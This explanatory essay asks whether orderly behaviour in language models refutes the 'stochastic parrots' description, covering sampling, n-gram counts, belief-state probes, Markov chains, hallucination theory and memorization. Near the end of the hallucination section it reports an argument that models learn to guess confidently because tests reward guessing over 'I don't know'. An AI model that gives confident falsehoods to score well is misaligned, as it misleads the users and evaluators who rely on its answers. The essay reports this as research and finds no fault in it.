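# Does systematic behaviour in language models refute the claim that they stitch text together haphazardly?

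## What the claim says and how a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large models of this kind. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning". The paper called such a system a "stochastic parrot", "stochastic" because chance plays a part in it and "parrot" because a parrot can repeat speech that it does not understand. Researchers have argued over this description since it was published.

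The sentence ends a paragraph that opens with a broader claim, that text from a language model is not grounded in "communicative intent", in "any model of the world" or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Most of the paper is about other topics, such as the energy that large models use and undocumented biases in training text. The parrot sentence comes from a passage on why people take machine text for meaningful speech. On this view, readers supply the coherence themselves because they cannot help looking for a speaker behind the words.

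Researchers have since found orderly procedures inside language models and rule-following in what the models write, and many writers take these findings to refute the description. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are no longer "mere stochastic parrots". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Bender and her co-authors on the 2021 paper have also explained what they meant, for instance in a June 2026 IEEE Spectrum interview with Bender that her University of Washington page lists, but people still attack and defend the original wording. Whether orderly behaviour refutes that wording depends on what "haphazardly" rules out, which is hard to judge without knowing how a model continues a text.

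### From a text to the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title, including three in the word *Energieinhalt*.

Given some text, the network predicts the next token by returning a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the four candidates shown are "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program then chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, a step called sampling. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", one between 0.77 and 0.92 selects "your", and anything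 higher selects "that". If the number selects "all", the program adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" from the original prompt is therefore 0.44 times 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats this cycle, one token at a time, until the answer is complete.

The probabilities themselves come from scores. The last step inside the network produces one number per token, which can be positive or negative, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

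probability of token *i* = exp(*s_i* / *T*) / sum over all tokens *j* of exp(*s_j* / *T*)

Here *s_i* is the score of token *i*, exp is the exponential function, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that is normally near 1. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The temperature changes how often the lower-ranked tokens are chosen, but not the ranking.

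As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and chance plays no part. Nucleus sampling is a compromise that draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90 percent of the total probability. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, illustrates the difference with a text that begins "The city of Paris is". The greedy continuation is "the capital of France", the nucleus continuation is about stunning architecture, and unrestricted sampling yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". The example is exaggerated, but unrestricted sampling can produce nonsense. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that would make no sense at a given point, and even if each has a tiny probability, their combined probability can be high enough that one is eventually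 drawn.

Training produces the scores. It starts with a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers in its formulas, also called parameters) are random, and runs the network over a huge amount of text. At each position, it compares the network's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the loss is 0.41 if the first token came next, 1.41 if the second did and 2.41 if the third did. An algorithm then nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss slightly, and moves on to the next batch of text.

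This loss, averaged over many texts, is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. If people continue a given sentence with "rain" three times out of four, the best prediction for "rain" is 0.75. So "probabilistic information about how they combine" fairly describes the goal of this training, but it doesn't specify how the network arrives at its probabilities. The network could recall similar phrases or work something out, and the same prediction would give the same loss.

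Chance affects three parts of this process: the starting weights, the order of the training texts, and the sampling of each token. According to one of the 2021 paper's authors, "stochastic" in the metaphor refers both to the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, and to the choice of a probable continuation when the model writes. This explanation is quoted in the comments under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

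The step from a text to a list of probabilities involves no chance. After training, the weights are fixed and the network multiplies and adds in a set order, so the same text should give the same probabilities every time. In practice, computers sometimes add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Sampling acts on the result of this computation and tells us little about the computation itself. For example, a program could roll dice to choose among three answers that someone had worked out carefully.

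### Stitching by counts

The 2021 sentence fits n-gram models almost word for word. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last few words in a body of text. A trigram model counts runs of three words, so it predicts from the last two. Slides from Bryn Mawr College show part of a trigram table for "He likes", in which "being" follows 2,026 times, "big" 380 times and "beer" 281 times. If these were the only continuations, the model would give "being" a probability of 2,026 out of 2,687, or 0.75, "big" 0.14 and "beer" 0.10. It would then sample the next word from these probabilities in exactly the same way as a large neural model does.

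In an earlier draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a sample of text generated when the table is made from Jane Austen's novels. It includes the phrase "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed and they perceived". Any three words in a row sound like Austen, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense because the model chooses each word using only the two before it.

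Longer runs of words help only up to a point. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, and most longer sequences never occur in any collection of text. Bender and colleagues mention an English n-gram model with 1.8 trillion entries, but they say such models usually use five words of context or fewer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, today's large models can use tens or hundreds of thousands of words at once. A plain table of counts would be useless at that length, since almost every text a user types would be missing from it.

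Bender and colleagues acknowledged that transformers (the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors) take in much larger windows of text than n-gram models and can produce text that seems coherent "even over paragraphs". Their example is GPT-3 answering questions about a Russian mercenary group, with one answer running to a full paragraph of biography. But they described the difference mainly as one of scale. Their history of the field treats n-gram models and transformers alike as systems "trained to predict sequences of words" that differ in the size of their training data and the range of their uses.

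This is a weak point in the paper, I would say, if one reads the parrot sentence as an account of mechanism.

The two kinds of model have the same task, and the slides in Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) also say that both assign probabilities and sample from them. But an n-gram model gets its probabilities from counts, while a large model learns to guess, and the shared task doesn't show that this guessing amounts to counting. The main essay in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* goes further and argues that the 2021 sentence describes Markov chains (processes in which the next step depends only on the current state), not transformers. A commenter replies that the paper makes only the weaker claim that models predict tokens from context, and that this claim was true. The label "Markov chain" settles less than either side might hope, because any model with a limited window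 is formally a Markov chain if the whole window counts as its state.

### Pretraining and post-training

Training a model to predict the next token in ordinary text, as described so far, is called pretraining. Pretraining alone gives a model some ability to answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The training text contains many lists of questions with their answers, so "Charles" is a probable continuation, and "Darwin" is a probable continuation after that.

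Developers now add a second phase, post-training. They train the model on hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, then on people's preferences between responses, and often on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where correct solutions earn a reward. The model still produces a probability for each token, and a program still uses these probabilities to sample the next one. But the probabilities now also reflect which responses raters preferred and which answers passed the checks, so they no longer estimate what would have come next in a collection of web pages.

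The 2021 paper predates most of this. According to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*, Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, submitted it for internal review on October 7, 2020. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Bender had shared a draft with a reporter by early December, and its title already included "Stochastic Parrots". The paper discusses fine-tuning, which at the time mostly meant adapting a pretrained model to a particular task such as classification. But its example of a model that writes is GPT-3, which had only been pretrained.

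Bender has applied the claim to models newer than GPT-3 and its contemporaries. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender (2024) repeated the sentence in a discussion of ChatGPT and similar products. She accounted for post-training by adding on her slides that the output is "likely to get high scores from human raters". Her version leaves out the clause about probabilistic information but keeps "haphazardly" and the denial of meaning. Evidence from newer models therefore bears on the claim as she makes it now, though it cannot show that the original claim was wrong about GPT-3.

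### Some terms for looking inside a network

Much of the evidence comes from researchers who examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If they overwrite "plural" with "singular" and the model's next word changes from "are" to "is", the model was probably using that information.

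A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step or task. It may carry out a general procedure or a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb that gives the right answer for some inputs. For example, adding column by column and carrying the tens is a general procedure that works for all whole numbers, while "if both numbers end in 5, the sum ends in 0" is a heuristic.

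Finally, a world model is an internal representation that the network uses to produce its output, and that represents the state of what the text is about, such as the position on a game board. This is narrower than how most people would read the 2021 paper's phrase "any model of the world". A network could have a world model of a board game but not of kitchens or elections.

### Three readings of "haphazardly"

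The word "haphazardly" has three readings that matter here. Someone who packs a suitcase haphazardly might grab clothes at random, have no system for what goes where, or give no thought to the destination. People use the word in similar ways about language models. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates at least seven claims made under the "parrot" label, but some of those are about goals or social standing.

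On the randomness reading, the claim is that a model's output is a matter of chance. A model that gave the same kind of answer under repeated sampling, or put nearly all of its probability on continuations that fit the text, would count against this, and anyone who has used a chatbot has seen such consistency. But showing that a model is consistent refutes very little, because the randomness reading is not a plausible account of what Bender and colleagues meant. A system that follows probabilistic information about word combinations is already far from pure chance. The Austen model would also pass this test, because its table always gives the same probabilities for the same two words.

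The no-method reading, which holds that the model joins pieces case by case without a general procedure, is harder to refute. To count against it, a model would have to solve problems too new for pieces of the training text to cover, and still succeed when the names, numbers or length change. Evidence from inside the model would also help, especially a circuit that carries out the steps of a procedure, together with interventions that change the answer as the procedure predicts. Success that depends on how familiar the wording is would support the reading. Bender and colleagues cited results of this sort, in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and showed that models had been relying on them.

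Many possibilities lie between these outcomes. A network might contain hundreds of heuristics that together cover most cases, which is more than stitching but less than a procedure. It might also have a method for one task and none for another. Bender and colleagues found the question of what models like GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure interesting, so they would hardly have been surprised to learn that a model had picked up some grammar.

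On the no-meaning reading, what the model does is unconnected to what the words mean, so correct output is luck. In her 2024 lecture, Bender said that correct output from a chatbot is "just by chance". *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report of the event in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes her as adding that "you might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives stock answers at random. She was arguing against replacing search engines with chatbots.

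Taken literally, the remark is easy to test. Random guessing on questions with four options gives about 25 percent correct answers, so a model that reliably does much better is not a Magic 8 ball. But Bender seems to have meant something else. The slides for the same lecture describe a hypothetical chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time and call it arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. Nobody would expect 95 percent from luck. A more charitable reading is that the system produces a sentence because the sentence is likely, and that its truth plays no part. High scores do not refute this reading, because true sentences may be common in the training text.

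Evidence that the output depends on the situation a text describes, and not only on its wording, would count against the charitable version of the claim. If it does, two very differently worded descriptions of the same situation should lead to the same conclusion, and a small change of wording that alters the situation should alter the answer. A world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation, would be even stronger evidence if editing that representation changed the output to match.

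Bender and colleagues based their argument for the no-meaning reading on the nature of language rather than on test results. They reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings and that training text consists only of forms, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning. Opponents dispute the last step. Jurafsky and Martin describe the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that some aspects of meaning can be learned from text alone because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If so, forms carry at least some information about meaning, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it a network can recover.

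A model could also use a method, contrary to the no-method reading, and still fit this one. For example, sorting words alphabetically requires a procedure but no knowledge of what the words mean. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* explicitly combines the two positions, describing reasoning as a behaviour that models can learn and perform without necessarily having a complete understanding of the concepts involved. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead disputes the view that word co-occurrence and surface patterns can ultimately explain everything a model does. Both works reject the parrot label, but a reader could accept the first work's argument without accepting the second's.

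These tests cannot assess part of what Bender and colleagues meant by "meaning". They tied meaning to communicative intent, and in a footnote they proposed distinguishing intent from mere control over style or topic by whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That accountability depends on companies' obligations, which cannot be determined by probing a model.

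## What theory says about learning structure from prediction

Training rewards accurate probabilities, however the network computes them. But some methods are more accurate than others, and for simple data sources mathematicians can work out exactly what the best possible predictor has to keep track of.

Suppose someone picks one of two identical-looking coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with a probability of 0.9, the other with a probability of 0.2. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the first coin and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with the second. Both coins were equally likely at the start, so after two heads the probability that this is the first coin has risen from 0.5 to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95. The best prediction for a third head averages the two coins, weighted by how probable each now is:

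0.953 × 0.9 + 0.047 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87

Statisticians call this procedure Bayesian updating. They call the probabilities of the hidden possibilities (here 0.95 and 0.05) the predictor's belief, though the term doesn't imply that the predictor has a mind.

A model that counts only what follows a single head instead gives another head a probability of (0.81 + 0.04) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.77, which is the share of heads followed by another head over many games. After two heads, this model's average loss on the next toss is 0.42, against 0.39 for the updating predictor, so training slightly favours updating. The gap is much wider in other cases, such as after ten heads and then a tail. The updating predictor still gives heads a probability of about 0.90, because one tail counts for little against ten heads, while the counting model uses only the tail and gives heads 0.28.

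A bigger table of counts that recorded what follows every pair of tosses would also give 0.87 after two heads, so we can't tell from this prediction alone which method produced it. But the table doubles in size with every extra toss it covers, reaching over a million rows at 20 tosses. Updating needs only one running number, the odds in favour of the first coin. Each head multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each tail divides them by 8, and this works for a sequence of any length, including one that has never occurred before.

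The best predictor in this game is both probabilistic and methodical. So even if a language model uses "probabilistic information" about how words combine, as Bender and colleagues wrote, it doesn't necessarily combine them haphazardly.

A document usually keeps to one language and topic, while the next may have others, much as the coin in the coin game stays the same throughout a game but differs between games. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model trained on sequences from such mixed sources necessarily adapts to its context. On their account, language models' ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt is a predictable result of ordinary pretraining.

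### Belief states inside trained networks

If good prediction requires a belief, a well-trained network might represent one in its activations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hidden Markov models, which are artificial processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The network receives only the tokens.

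One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state emits a different token most often. A follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), uses a version in which the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's most likely token with probability 0.6, or each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these rules starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After one A, the probabilities are 0.6 for the state that mostly emits A and 0.2 for each of the others. A second A changes them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, whereas a B would have changed them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17 for the states that mostly emit A, B and C respectively.

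Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every sequence of tokens corresponds to a point, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could compute this pattern before looking inside the network, so it was a demanding prediction.

They trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input. Then they fitted a probe, a linear regression, to map these activations to the correct points in the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on only 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, and it became sharper over the course of training. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each input was assigned the wrong point, the probe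 put everything near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply a result of the probe being flexible enough to fit any target.

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. The process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and then starts again. An observer has to work out where in this cycle the process is. There are 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95. (R² measures how much of the variation in one quantity another accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) The distances between representations matched distances between next-token predictions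 much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

Training a network only to predict the next token still rewards it for keeping distinctions that don't affect that token. Such a distinction can matter three tokens later, and because training penalizes errors at every position, a network that had discarded it would be penalized for predicting badly there. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also points out that two contexts that lead to nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions about the future, even if their tokens differ. In these processes, good prediction depends on the situation behind the tokens. If the same were true of ordinary language, it would count against the no-meaning reading.

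Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs step by step. Piotrowski and colleagues examined how small single-layer transformers form these beliefs. Bayesian updating processes tokens one at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, processes them all at once. In the networks they studied, attention added up a separate correction for each earlier token, and a token's weight shrank by a constant factor with each step back (0.55 in the version above). The next part of the network then converted this sum into nearly the right belief.

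Their equations also predicted when this would fail. If the hidden state changes too often, the influence of earlier tokens should alternate between positive and negative. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because its attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did worse on such data, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

All of these networks were trained on the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source language models without further training. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, using 40 such processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then overwrote the belief information at the last ten positions with a belief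 from a different sequence. The model's prediction shifted to what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. They acknowledge that a belief includes information about the next token, and that this information alone could have caused the shift.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments but concluded that language models do not carry out optimal updating, even where using a longer history would reduce the loss. They compared 12 models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, then intervened on the activations of one of the 12, Qwen-3-1.7B. The representation that steered its output best was that of a "soft n-gram" predictor, which learns from the prompt how much weight to give each of the last few tokens. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read off the correct belief,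 but replacing the activations did not steer the output towards the new belief.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A belief computed from the last few letters is often close to one computed from all of them, and Balcells and colleagues also found that the models predicted only about as well as a predictor with a short window. For Qwen3.5-9B, that window was typically three to five letters. A soft n-gram is closer to the 2021 description than Bayesian updating is, because it relies on how recent tokens combine. But it is still a procedure, and the models apply it to letter sequences that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

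There is little evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in a model's activations on natural text. It found one group of features for which both prediction tests and interventions supported interpreting them as representing a belief. It also warns that such shapes can arise when features cover different regions of some other variable.

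### In what sense a language model is a Markov chain

The coin game is a Markov chain if its state is the predictor's belief, which already contains everything useful about earlier tosses, but not if its state is only the last toss, because earlier tosses also carry information about the coin.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context window is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are whole contexts. Each move adds one token to the end of the text, with the probability that the model gives that token. Once the window is full, each move also drops the oldest token.

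If a model is small enough, one can write out its entire chain. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones in which each digit depended on the sum of the previous three. The network's window held up to three digits, so there were 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts of one to three digits. They gave the network all 14 and obtained the complete table of its probabilities for the next digit.

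This is impossible for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 50,000^1,000 contexts, or 10^4,699. No table of counts could have that many rows, and no collection of text could fill more than a tiny fraction of them. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible moves at about 10^9,632, compared with about 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. The network has to compute nearly all of these probabilities for contexts that did not appear in its training text.

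The theorem doesn't show how the model computes its probabilities. The proof makes no assumptions about the inside of the network, so it applies equally to a table of counts and to a predictor that updates beliefs. One consequence for the output is that if the model keeps writing for long enough, the probabilities of what it writes stop depending on the prompt. In the 14-context example, this took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2.

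Saying that a language model is a Markov chain, or that it is not, is misleading unless the speaker says what the states are. Calling it a Markov chain suggests something like the Austen model, which chooses each word from the last two. Denying that it is one is correct if the states are short runs of words but wrong if they are whole contexts, and it wrongly suggests that the mathematics of Markov chains does not apply to language models.

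### Why good prediction produces some false statements

Statistical theory predicts that language models will make some kinds of false statements, or hallucinations, and even roughly how often, though these look like the clearest evidence of haphazard stitching. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, but the correct date is in autumn.

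The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this idea to the pieces of information in a model's output. They consider "arbitrary" facts, which no rule connects to anything else in the training text, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They prove that, for such facts, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate at least close to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors.

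Suppose, for example, that 20 percent of the birthday mentions in a collection of text are of people whose birthday appears there only once. By a standard estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of the birthday mentions in new text will be of people whose birthdays were missing from the collection. If a model trained on the collection matches the distribution of real text, about 20 percent of its birthday statements must also be about people whose birthdays it has not seen. It can only guess those dates, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

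The 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability, the error rate on birthdays is at least

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the fraction of training examples whose prompt appears only once, *N* is the number of examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 0.2, *N* is 100 million and *δ* is zero, the error rate is at least 0.18.

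Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If a model consistently gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, and training usually makes such easy improvements. The theory also has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns showed that hallucination depends on the novelty of the training data in the way Kalai and Vempala predicted.

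Bender's remark that correct output is "just by chance" is about right for birthdays that the training text never mentions, since a guess would succeed about once in 365 tries. But in the theory, this holds only for arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule that determines them. They also find none for errors on facts that the training text repeats often.

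Models do make mistakes on systematic facts, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences. It therefore makes the same predictions for "her mind" and "his mind" in both, and is wrong at least half the time across the two. This mistake comes from a poor model, and a model with a longer context avoids it.

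Not every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database and a calculator that otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. Post-training could move a model in this direction. They argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in *Nature*. If this argument is right, confident falsehoods are partly a learned strategy for tests, which is a different fault from stitching words together without method.

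### What the theory leaves open

These results show what structure helps prediction, but a given network may not have learned it. Real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss, and a network that did could still work differently inside. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly solves the task with two random bits and a dependent third, yet a linear probe would not find the beliefs in it. In natural language, a full belief about everything that might lie behind a text would need more numbers than a network has activations, so the network could at best store a compressed version.

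Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that a network has learned the rule behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very well. Once adapted to predict the forces on the planets, the model gave answers that followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's, and the law changed with the task.

Even a perfect match on the training data would not fully rule out the no-method reading, because that reading depends on what happens with new names, numbers and lengths. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), a study of networks in a setting close to the coin game, acknowledges that its own analysis of the ideal learner gives no prediction about sequences held out of training. In the coin game, a table of counts that covers every training sequence and a predictor that updates its odds can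 have exactly the same loss on those sequences. Their predictions differ only when someone tosses the coin more times than the table covers.

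## How far word-sequence counts predict what models write

No table of counts can cover every context a language model might receive, but researchers can still check how often counts would predict the same next word as the model. This requires the model's training text, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models with open training data, usually ones without post-training.

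### Finding the closest counting rule

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares the predictions of transformers with those of a family of counting rules. Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens, and it keeps each token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. If the text ends in "the tired dog", a rule that keeps all three words is an ordinary n-gram rule, which counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. A rule that drops "tired" counts what followed "the dog". A rule that replaces "tired" with a wildcard pools the counts for "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase with one word between "the" and "dog". The counts then become probabilities as they did in the trigram table for "He likes".

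Seven tokens allow 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice. One model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. The test passages came from stories and articles outside the training text.

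| How the rule is chosen | Same top choice, TinyStories | Same top choice, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent run of tokens that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best length of run, picked separately for each prediction | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best of all 378 rules, picked separately for each prediction | 78.0% | 65.0% |

A different measure of closeness raises the last row to 79 and 68 percent, which are the figures people usually quote from this work.

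These figures overstate how well the counts predict the model, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's answer. Suppose ten unrelated rules each match the model's top choice 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent, even though each rule alone usually fails. The effect is smaller here because Nguyen's rules overlap a lot and had to match the whole list of probabilities, but the 21-point gap between the first and last rows comes entirely from choosing among rules in hindsight. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would always contain a match, and therefore also reports how far the probabilities themselves differ. On average, turning the best rule's prediction into the model's would require moving 27 percent of the probability on TinyStories and 39 percent on Wikipedia.

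A program that wrote text with these rules would have to decide which tokens matter before it knew the answer, and the study does not explain how a model might do that. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations.

Early in training, the model's predictions move closer to all the rules. Later they move away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but keep moving closer to those that use six or seven. Counts of short sequences therefore describe a partly trained model better than a finished one.

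In a larger study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability a model gave to each word from three numbers: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it. For each snapshot, they used one set of weights for all words instead of picking a rule for each word. At an early point in training, these numbers accounted for 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' log probabilities. The fit then got worse, but apart from the very first steps it never fell below 50 percent.

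Half the variation is a lot for such a crude formula to explain, but some of it is easy to get because any competent predictor will give common words higher probabilities than rare ones. The fit also fell most in the largest models, during the same phase of training in which they began to beat the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the largest models' predictions reflect more complex cues by then.

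### Matches of any length

Nguyen's rules stop at seven tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a search engine for text collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. The search engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All the places where a phrase such as "educated at Trinity" begins are therefore next to each other. To count the phrase, a program only has to find the first and last of these entries, which takes a fraction of a second however long the phrase is.

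To predict the next token, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the text that also occurs in a large collection of text, and counts what came after it there. Liu, Min and colleagues tested this on human writing, using a 360-billion-token collection with documents that overlapped the test removed. Infini-gram gave the correct next token a probability above 0.5 in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a model limited to five-token sequences. When the matched ending was at least 15 tokens long, infini-gram was right over 75 percent of the time. It was good at completing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

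They then gave several language models the first 50 tokens of human documents and let them continue. Infini-gram predicted the models' text about as well as it had predicted human text. Its predictions matched more often for larger models and greedy decoding, and less often when sampling was more random.

This result makes it hard to use agreement with counts as evidence of stitching, because very different procedures can give the same output, as in the coin game. People also repeat stock phrases and finish long words in the only possible way, but this doesn't show that they write by looking up word sequences.

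Some direct evidence also suggests that models don't simply reproduce the counts. GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, was trained on the same collection of text that infini-gram searched. Adding infini-gram's predictions to GPT-J's closed 12 percent of the gap between GPT-J's performance and perfect prediction on a standard measure. The addition should have changed little if GPT-J already predicted by looking up the longest match. Mixing in the counts may harm free writing, however. In preliminary experiments, infini-gram sometimes chose an irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic.

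*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained transformers on artificial text generated by n-gram models. Transformers can represent any n-gram model in principle, but when the n-gram probabilities were arbitrary, the transformers learned them less well than a program that counted n-grams.

### Word-for-word copying

Models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text exactly. This behaviour, called memorization, is the most literal form of what Bender and colleagues described.

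*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) tested whether a model is copying its training text when it is very sure of several tokens in a row. It used Pythia, a family of models with open training data. A version with 6.9 billion parameters continued 800 snippets from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects, producing 4,701 runs of six tokens in which it gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 percent of these runs occurred in the training text. The share was 67 percent for drugs, where long names recur, and 25 percent for nuclear physics. The search tool divided text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some matches. On the other hand, 21 percent of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which itself came from the training text.

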